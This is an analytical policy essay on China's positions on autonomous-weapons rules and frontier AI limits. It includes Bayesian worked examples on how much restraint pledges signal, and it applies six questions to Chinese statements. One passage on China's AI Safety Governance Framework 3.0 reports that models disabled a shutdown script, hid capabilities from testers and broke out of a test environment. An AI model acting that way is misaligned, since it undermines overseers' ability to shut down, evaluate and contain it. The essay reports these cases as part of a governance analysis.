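China did not block the report, but neither the *Post*'s account, as IANS relays it, nor that of Human Rights Watch describes what China did during those 15 hours. The Chinese delegation may have defended the safeguards, welcomed their removal or simply waited. The press accounts report nothing from the delegation, but this is weak evidence for any of these, since the journalists relied on three people familiar with the closed discussions and were interested mainly in the two countries doing the rewriting.

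A few days later the CCW's parties met in public to prepare for their November conference, and China was the first country to speak in the general debate. It favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped the group's report would lead to a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). New Zealand, Austria, Sri Lanka and Panama asked for negotiations on binding rules. France wanted a mandate to "discuss a future instrument", and Japan wanted to continue "substantive discussions".

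China's procedural request was no bolder than those of France and Japan, but China went further on substance than the United States and Russia. The American delegate praised the report for clarifying how existing law applies, and Russia complained that some governments and campaigners were using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify prohibitions. All three powers praised the CCW as a forum. China called its role irreplaceable, the United States called it the best and most credible place for the work, and Russia valued its decisions by consensus.

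The plan before the November conference came from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador. In a draft of 23 October he proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. The conference started badly on 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. By its midpoint 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but their numbers were no help in a body that works by consensus. Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

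| Stage | What the text would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Draft of 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same, with all the operative parts in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol |
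| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly insisted that he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and the countries that wanted a treaty gradually gave way to keep him and the Americans in the talks. The final mandate runs for two years, and states can still produce a protocol under it if they all agree. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, the Associated Press reported.

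CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the large arms producers that opposed a stronger text. Løvold's account doesn't show whether China helped either side, and a delegation doesn't need to speak when another is already making its objections. Still, the outcome fits China's September position fairly well. It keeps the subject in the CCW, preserves every state's veto and postpones the question of whether any rules would be binding.

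### How far the comparison goes

China, the United States, Russia, France, Britain, India and Israel say very different things about a treaty, but none of them has offered a new ban on an autonomous weapon it is known to own. This is strong evidence for the view, although the seven cases are not independent, since Britain and France coordinate with the United States and several of these governments respond to each other.

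"Every" is too strong, though. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and one of the world's larger armies, and it has been asking for a ban for more than a decade. In March it argued that states should judge new safeguards by whether they meet this century's challenges, not by whether older law already contains them. Pakistan also has a selfish reason to want a treaty, because India is richer and can buy more Harops. So a state's position probably depends less on the size of its army than on how much it would lose under the rule.

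That version of the view also fits the change in China's position. In 2018, when China was further behind the United States in military AI, it asked to negotiate a protocol. By 2024 it had much more military AI to protect, and it wanted to wait until conditions were ripe. Other things changed in those years, including relations with Washington, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The best argument that China differs from other major powers is that it has offered more on paper than the United States or Russia. China says it supports a legally binding instrument, and in 2022 it proposed prohibiting a class of autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines, and they have voted against resolutions on which China only abstained. If all major powers behaved alike, China would presumably have done the same.

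Critics reasonably reply that, under the consensus rule, China can support a treaty or abstain without giving anything up while others block it. China then gets the same result as Russia and the United States, with a better reputation.

But the reply applies to many other governments too. Most of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October have no prospect of building a drone swarm, so they gave up nothing by voting yes. The United States also gave up nothing with its gestures of support in 2023 and 2024. If a government really sacrifices nothing by offering support, it is hard to see why China has offered so little. It could have voted yes in 2023 and 2025, when Russia's opposition was certain. Perhaps it didn't want to isolate Russia, or perhaps its officials believe that a yes vote might one day be held against them, in which case they don't regard such statements as entirely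 without consequence.

This view also does not answer the critics' main complaint. If major powers generally offer bans that spare their own weapons, then China's offer spares China's weapons, and it is no more reliable because others do the same. The comparison mainly affects judgements about China's character. It removes one argument that China is less honest than other powers about autonomous weapons, and it equally weakens the claim that China is unusually willing to accept limits.

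Outsiders would learn much more from a case in which China was the last obstacle or the deciding vote. If the United States and Russia accepted a clause in the 2027 and 2028 talks requiring every autonomous weapon to have a working recall link, China could no longer rely on them to block it. It would have to choose between the clause and the swarms its companies advertise as able to fight without a signal.

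## How much a low-cost pledge should change a reader's estimate

China's weapons pledge is evidence that it would accept a binding limit only if governments willing to accept one are more likely to make such a pledge than unwilling governments are. Critics think both kinds of government would make it, so the pledge doesn't change their estimate. Anyone who finds it reassuring must think that an unwilling government would often not have made it. Comparing China with other major powers is, in effect, a way to gather evidence on how often unwilling governments make such pledges. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much the difference in likelihood should change a reader's estimate.

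### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government would accept a binding limit on some weapon. The government then makes a vague pledge to support such a limit. The analyst guesses that a willing government would have a 90 percent chance of making this pledge. An unwilling one would have a 70 percent chance, because it would gain praise and lose nothing. These numbers are invented and are not estimates about China.

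Out of 1,000 such governments, 300 would be willing, and 270 of those would make the pledge. Of the 700 unwilling governments, 490 would make it too. That makes 760 pledges, of which 270 come from willing governments:

(0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.36

So the analyst's estimate should rise from 0.30 to about 0.36.

Now suppose that the government instead does something expensive, such as destroying a stock of the weapons while foreign inspectors watch. Even a willing government might hesitate, so the analyst puts its probability at 0.5. An unwilling government would hardly ever do it, so its probability is 0.05:

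(0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.15 ÷ 0.185 ≈ 0.81

The costly act is much better evidence of willingness than the pledge, even though a willing government is less likely to perform it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a willing government is than an unwilling one to take each step. A willing government is about 1.3 times as likely to make the pledge and about 10 times as likely to perform the act.

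The result also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand:

| Starting estimate | After the vague pledge | After the costly act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Two analysts can therefore agree about how much a pledge is worth and still disagree about the government that made it.

The guess about how many unwilling governments would make the pledge matters just as much. If they were as likely to make it as willing ones, the estimate would stay at 0.30. If only half of them would make it, the estimate would rise to 0.44. A similar guess matters for the costly act. If one unwilling government in five would perform it, the estimate would reach only 0.52.

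Repeating a pledge adds very little evidence, because a government that has made a pledge once can repeat it just as easily whether or not it is willing to keep it. An analyst who counted five repetitions as five separate pieces of evidence would mistakenly raise their estimate from 0.30 to 0.60.

Refusing to make an easy pledge can be more informative than making it. In the example, only 30 of the 240 governments that stay silent are willing, so silence lowers the estimated probability that a government is willing from 0.30 to about 0.13. By the same reasoning, the refusals of April 2018 may have revealed more about the five states that objected than the pledge revealed about China. But this holds only if willing governments nearly always make such pledges, and some of the five may have refused because they feared pressure for a wider ban.

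### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker gives up nothing to make, can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when her employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would be miserable in it, Sally has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If everyone wants the demanding job because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

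Many cases lie in between. Sally may want to exaggerate her ability a little to earn more, but not so much that she ends up in a job she can't do. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can still convey rough information in such cases. If Sally could name an exact level of ability, she would always name a slightly higher one, and the employer would learn to discount it. If she can only choose between a few broad categories, claiming the next one up may be too big an exaggeration to be worth the risk. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the broader the categories have to be.

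Governments that compete over weapons but also fear an accidental war are in a similar position. Vague statements may be the most they can credibly tell each other, so vagueness alone is not a sign of a trick.

Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two rivals are deciding whether to build a weapon, and each would rather build it whatever the other does. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint fails both tests.

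Suppose instead that each government would rather hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits alone. A promise to hold back is then self-committing but not self-signaling, because a government that secretly plans to build the weapons also gains if its rival holds back. In Farrell and Rabin's version, a hunter who goes after rabbits scores 8 if her partner waits for the stag and 7 if the partner hunts rabbits too, so she wants her partner to believe she will hunt the stag even when she won't. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises carry no information. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talking would help the hunters cooperate anyway.

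China's critics describe something like a prisoner's dilemma, while its officials describe a stag hunt. A government in either situation could make the same promise, so the wording of China's pledge doesn't show which description is right.

A pledge that demands little of a government can also matter later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, treats diplomatic statements as noisy evidence, but not worthless. Public commitments give audiences at home and abroad something to hold a government to, and diplomacy creates channels through which governments can negotiate commitments that demand more of them. For example, if China opposed a rule requiring recall links, other delegations could quote its 2022 paper, which lists being impossible to stop as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon.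 That might embarrass China's diplomats and give the other delegations a position to bargain from, but it would not bind China.

A stronger argument for taking diplomats' words seriously applies mostly to threats. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a state that feels menaced can find new allies, build arms or strike first. In his model, an adversary's costless statements can change what others believe about its intentions. Because a hostile statement may drive others to arm, a government has a reason not to make one lightly. A promise of restraint doesn't carry that risk, because it gives others no reason to arm.

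### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is one that an insincere speaker would find too damaging to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that hurts them only if they break it, such as a public vow to defend an ally, after which voters would punish a retreat. Or they can sink costs by accepting a loss up front, whatever happens next. Mobilizing troops is the usual example, because the government has to pay for fuel and wages even if the crisis ends the following day.

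In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. With tied hands, this is because a leader who means to fight loses nothing by making the strongest possible vow, since he expects to keep it. Rivals can therefore treat a half-hearted vow as a sign of weakness, and a bluffer would have to make the strongest vow and risk the full penalty for breaking it to be believed. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

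Fearon himself wondered why the logic against bluffing seems to fail in some actual cases. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers part of an answer. Mobilization sinks costs because it takes money, and it ties hands because it makes victory more likely if war comes. When Slantchev put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible again.

Experiments suggest that people respond to costly signals, at least when the costs are large. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals influenced their judgements of another side's resolve. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two types to Fearon's list. Installment costs fall due later whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are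 payments a government makes now but can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments, for three of the four types, a small cost made a signal no more credible than a free one, but a large cost made it much more credible. Reducible costs helped even when they were small. If governments judge restraint pledges in the same way, a token sacrifice will usually earn no more trust than words alone.

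This research is mostly about threats, whereas a restraint pledge is an assurance. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that assurances are harder to make credible than threats. A public that dislikes a foreign rival may not punish its leader for breaking a promise to that rival, and several experiments have found the penalty to be weaker than for abandoned threats, or absent. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found the penalty could be enough to make assurances credible. In China, voters cannot remove the leadership, so most of the penalty would have to come from other governments.

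Yoder also points out that a rising power has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. His example is China in the early 2000s, when even a China hostile to the American-led order would have cooperated with it to protect its economic growth. This makes the limits China accepted in the 1990s less useful for predicting what it would accept now. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which concern motivated a cooperative act, as with China's export restrictions on legged robots.

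A 2023 CSET brief on signalling in AI policy lists unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies among the ways a government can tie its hands. Such statements and votes do this only if the government could plausibly want to break its word and others would notice if it did, so a promise never to use a weapon that no army wants does not constrain the government.

Patell and Guest argue that sinking costs can fail to show restraint, because an aggressive state may gain so much from lulling its rivals that it will accept any loss that a restrained state would accept. They prefer arrangements that change what the government stands to gain later, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the promise, although they admit that governments have little experience with these. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more hopeful. In his model, states can reassure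 each other as long as trustworthy ones are willing to take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. An act of restraint would then be convincing if it left a government somewhat exposed to cheating by its rivals.

### Why a weak pledge is not evidence of bad faith

A weak offer is not necessarily a sign of insincerity, even if one would expect a sincere government to offer more. In the invented example, the vague pledge slightly raised the estimate. It would have lowered the estimate only if unwilling governments were more likely than willing ones to make such a pledge.

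The estimate can fall if the government makes the vague pledge but doesn't perform the more demanding act. Suppose the two choices are independent. A willing government would do this with probability 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and an unwilling one with probability 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. The estimate then falls from 0.30 to about 0.22. The missing act alone would have lowered it to 0.18, so the pledge still raises the estimate slightly.

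Even the absence of an act of reassurance may be weak evidence of a government's intentions. Yoder notes that such acts usually hurt honest governments too. A state that gives up a weapon becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to third countries, so a peaceful government may refuse to go first. If only one willing government in ten would perform such an act, its absence would lower the estimate from 0.30 to just 0.29. This fits the Chinese officials' case for a conditional offer quite well.

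Accusing a government of bad faith is also a stronger claim than calling it unwilling, because a government may sincerely propose a narrow ban and still refuse a wider one.

### Why keeping a promise may prove little

Governments often point to their record of keeping agreements, as China did in 2025 when it wrote that it had faithfully fulfilled its CCW obligations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain why such a record can mislead in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment mattered little.

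Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has done harm. She hears few mistakes and concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier pieces, such as Haydn rather than Mahler. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep.

To allow for this, they measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits but also a stronger temptation to cheat. In their numerical example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

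Several well-known agreements were shallow by this measure. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels. The second, in 1979, would have let each side increase its number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came before states ratified it. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its members, Japan above all, broke it repeatedly.

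Depth is hard to measure, though, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. The agreements that cut American and Soviet missiles around the end of the Cold War look deep and did not provide for punishing violations, which counts against the argument. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system that had built those missiles no longer existed, so the cuts may have required less than they seem to. That may be true, but a critic who can decide afterwards what would have happened without a treaty can make almost any treaty look shallow.

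China has pledged not to use a weapon that nobody is known to have. A government would have kept that promise whether or not it was willing to accept limits, so China's clean record should not change a reader's estimate of its willingness. A clean record on nuclear testing is better evidence, because keeping that promise requires some restraint.

### Six questions to ask of any restraint pledge

These arguments suggest six questions to ask when a government promises restraint:

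1. **Which activity would it limit?** An unwilling government can promise not to use a weapon more easily than it can promise not to build one.
2. **How does it define the class?** If the definition leaves out everything that the government wants, even strict rules will have no depth.
3. **What must happen first?** A condition that the government can itself prevent from being met allows it to promise without any risk of having to deliver.
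4. **Who else must join?** It is reasonable to wait for rivals in a stag hunt, but when one of them is sure to refuse, an unwilling government can make the same offer safely.
5. **How can others check compliance?** Other governments cannot punish a breach they cannot see. For more than twenty years, oil tankers ignored international limits on what they could discharge at sea. Owners complied almost perfectly once the rules required special ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate.
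6. **What does the government give up?** The answer should compare the promise with what the government would probably have done anyway.

China's pledge on autonomous weapons does badly on most of them:

| Question | Answer for China's pledge |
|---|---|
| Activity | Use only in 2018, probably use and transfer in 2022, unstated since 2024 |
| Class | Weapons with all five characteristics |
| Prior condition | None stated in 2018; since 2024, circumstances that China can help to delay |
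| Other members | In practice, the United States and Russia |
| Checks | None proposed |
| Sacrifice | No weapon it is known to have or want |

An unwilling government could have made this pledge almost as easily as a willing one, so the pledge justifies a small increase in the estimate, like the vague pledge in the example. The size of the increase depends on how many unwilling governments would have stayed silent as a precaution.

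The six answers do not count equally. If China extended its ban to development, dropped its conditions and invited inspectors without changing the five-part definition, it would give up some secrecy but no weapons that its armed forces want. It would give up more under a ban on use alone if that ban covered weapons they do want.

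## What China has said about limiting frontier AI

As of early December 2026, no known official Chinese statement proposes a cap on AI models' capabilities or a halt to training them. Chinese leaders have said since 2023 that AI must stay under human control, and a Chinese standards committee now describes in some detail how people might lose that control. But the clearest limit China has accepted concerns nuclear weapons, and its binding domestic rules mostly govern what AI services may show the public.

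### Declarations by China's leaders

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short policy statement, on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on his Belt and Road investment programme. In it, China asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and called for tests matched to a system's level of risk. It also asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI. China was sharper in its objections, opposing exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, by which it presumably meant American restrictions on chip exports.

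Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe. The declaration is not legally binding and forbids nothing. But by signing it, the Chinese government formally acknowledged that frontier AI might be catastrophic, which any government that wanted limits would have to believe.

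At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement about identifying thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit declaration, which contained much less about catastrophic risk and which the United States and Britain refused to sign. China has signed the general texts but not the one that mentioned thresholds, though it may have had diplomatic reasons for each choice.

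The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, also sets no limit on frontier AI. Its provisions on restraint cover risk assessments, graded management of AI systems and shared information about threats. Much of the rest is about spreading AI faster.

Xi has kept to the 2023 formula. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters overview in The Straits Times. At the White House that September, he told President Trump that people must keep control of the technology and that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to the official readout in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

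China did not explain in any of these texts how much control is enough. A company that can switch off its servers could claim to have its model under control, and so could one that checks every action the model takes. Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* that China's foreign ministry promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in November 2022, when it presented a paper on AI ethics to the parties of the CCW. The ministry's spokesman used the same three adjectives in September 2026, but the phrase is easy to repeat, so its reuse adds almost no evidence.

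At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes of a car, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. He also warned against disorderly competition between countries. The brake comparison fits most Chinese policy on AI safety, which treats safety as a way to develop AI quickly.

Leaders' statements carry more weight in China than in many other countries because ministries have to turn them into policy. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the country's AI safety frameworks as a way to carry out the 2023 initiative. Xi's phrase therefore gives Chinese officials a reason to work on loss of control, but it is not a promise that other governments could hold China to.

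### Human control over nuclear and other weapons

Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. The understanding is not a treaty and binds the two countries only politically, but it does better on the six questions than anything else in this field. It covers a specific act and a weapon that both countries own. China attached no condition, and the only other government that had to agree, the United States, did so at the meeting.

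The understanding still leaves room for AI to influence a decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could analyse radar data and tell a leader that missiles were on their way, and he might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. He would still be in control in the sense that the two presidents affirmed. Nobody can check compliance either, because no nuclear power lets foreigners inspect its command system.

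It is hard to say how much China gave up. The Communist Party is reluctant to let its officers decide for themselves, so it would be very unlikely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. But a country with a few hundred warheads might worry that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond, and a system that retaliated automatically would address that worry. The Soviet Union built something close to such a system in the 1980s. China therefore gave up an option that a nuclear power has had reason to want, which its pledge on autonomous weapons did not require.

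The United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China did so six months later. This is a better example of China following an American limit on military AI than anything from the summits on responsible military AI. It supports the view that China's offers are sincere but conditional, but only modestly, because the limit required so little of either side.

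Xi and President Trump may have reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways, as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

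The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone in a swarm chose a target, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave every target to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The wording also comes from an American account, and China does not seem to have published its own version.

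After President Trump and Xi met in September, the White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text of the same agreement calls it AI throughout. The name doesn't matter much, but the mismatch suggests that American summaries may slightly overstate what Xi accepted.

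At the United Nations, China's diplomats have been vaguer than Bessent. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons. A year later Sun Xiaobo, who heads the ministry's arms control department, gave the General Assembly's disarmament committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control".

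The word "relevant" lets China decide which systems Sun meant. "Differentiated regulation" probably refers to China's 2022 division of weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Sun also wanted security rules balanced against technological development. Like the ministry's earlier papers, his speech was about weapons, so it would not restrict a company or army training a very capable general-purpose model.

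### The dialogue with the United States

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks about AI, "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The two countries' negotiators had already discussed AI that month during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

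China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent described a more ambitious agenda before the November meeting. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

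A promise to talk does not limit AI, but an alert channel relies on governments promptly reporting their own failures, which a secretive government dislikes doing. Whether they will report them depends on details they have not published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Neither announcement defines what counts as an incident.

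Xi sounds keener on rules than President Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at their September meeting while Trump resisted them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, and Xi called for coordination on safety.

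As in the weapons talks, a Chinese leader who calls for safeguards while the American president rules them out will look responsible without having to deliver any. But Xi can hardly be blamed for President Trump's refusal, and a sincere Chinese leader would have asked for much the same thing. A specific Chinese proposal would help show whether Xi is sincere. If China named a test that both countries' models should pass before release, the United States and, in practice, Chinese companies would have to accept or refuse it.

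### Replies to calls for a slowdown

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called on companies to slow development of the most advanced models. The Chinese government, which had never before had to respond to such a proposal from the industry's leaders, replied twice in two days.

China's first reply was hostile. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports him saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting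 the United States to curb China's capabilities. Few governments would welcome a slowdown offered on those terms, so the reply is poor evidence of how China would treat one that limited both countries equally.

The following day a Bloomberg reporter asked for more detail, and Guo was milder. In the transcript that Sina reposted, he said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must regulate it and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. He also argued that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone. China wanted all countries to build a broadly agreed framework, mainly through the UN.

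Guo neither accepted a slowdown nor rejected one outright. The reporter had also asked how China judges the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons. Guo spoke generally of preventing "abuse and malicious use" and did not mention biology.

Other parts of the Chinese state were more worried about American models than about Chinese ones. The day before Guo's first reply, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security, The Straits Times reported. His fear gives China a reason both to want limits on AI and to keep building its own, as does Chinese strategists' anxiety about American military AI.

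On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more definite proposal that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. No official Chinese reply was known as of 5 December, but five days is too short for that to mean much.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official Chinese writing on loss of control is in a series of frameworks from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It has published a framework every September since 2024, and its account of the danger has become more urgent each time.

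In the first version, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the second version, from September 2025, it considered that an AI might do these things after a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and it added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times cites an expert commentary on the regulator's website that explained the principle as a guard against threats to human survival.

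TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on the day of Guo's first reply, no longer places all of this in the future. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It adds that the speed and direction of this progress might exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. A separate box summarizes industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their capabilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

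This frank description, unlike China's list of unacceptable weapons, covers things that developers have already seen, so a rule based on it would apply to real models.

However, the committee did not write a rule. In its opening principles, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", asks for tolerance toward research, and promises to "actively study" shared norms for catastrophic risks. It also wants AI to stay under human control at all times, and timely measures against threats to human survival. It calls for grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The intelligence criterion could one day become a threshold for frontier models.

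The framework is not binding. On state television, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng called it guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. This gives it some force, since Chinese companies have good reason to please their regulator. According to Xinhua, research institutes and companies helped to write it, so it is less likely to contain anything they would find very burdensome.

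Officials concede that the testing is incomplete. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails urgently needed to catch up. In the same report, an official of a state research institute described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. If China builds this system, outsiders will be able to ask what the checks found.

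As a technical document for engineers, the framework may be somewhat better evidence of what officials think than a speech for foreigners, but the committee clearly had foreign readers in mind too, since it published the Chinese and English texts in a single volume. The framework also makes a political complaint, listing among the safety risks of AI "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software.

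### Companies and scientists

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, be more open about their systems and study the risks of frontier AI. A research institute of the industry ministry houses the alliance's secretariat and helped to organize the commitments, so the state evidently approved. But the commitments are voluntary, and no signatory promised to stop at any level of danger.

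Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had gone further. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined Western and other companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This is the nearest a Chinese developer has come to accepting a conditional development ban. Only concern for its reputation holds Zhipu to the promise, which does not bind the Chinese government.

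In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework of thresholds, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The risks it covers include help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government has not made these lines compulsory, but they show that Chinese institutions can write thresholds when they want to.

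The strongest statements have come from scientists. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance. Yao also signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

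None of this commits China, although people like Xue have access to officials and may influence them. The scientists and officials differ most clearly on AI self-improvement. The scientists would forbid it without human approval, while the standards committee, which believes it has already begun, recommends paying attention to it.

### The six questions applied

The table applies the six questions to the official statements. It excludes companies and scientists because they cannot make commitments for the state. The second-to-last row relies on Bessent's account.

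| Statement | Activity it limits | Class it covers | Prior condition | Others who must join | Checks | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None | All AI | None | All countries, ideally | Proposes risk tests | Nothing definite |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Mainly frontier AI | None | 27 countries and the EU | None | Nothing definite |
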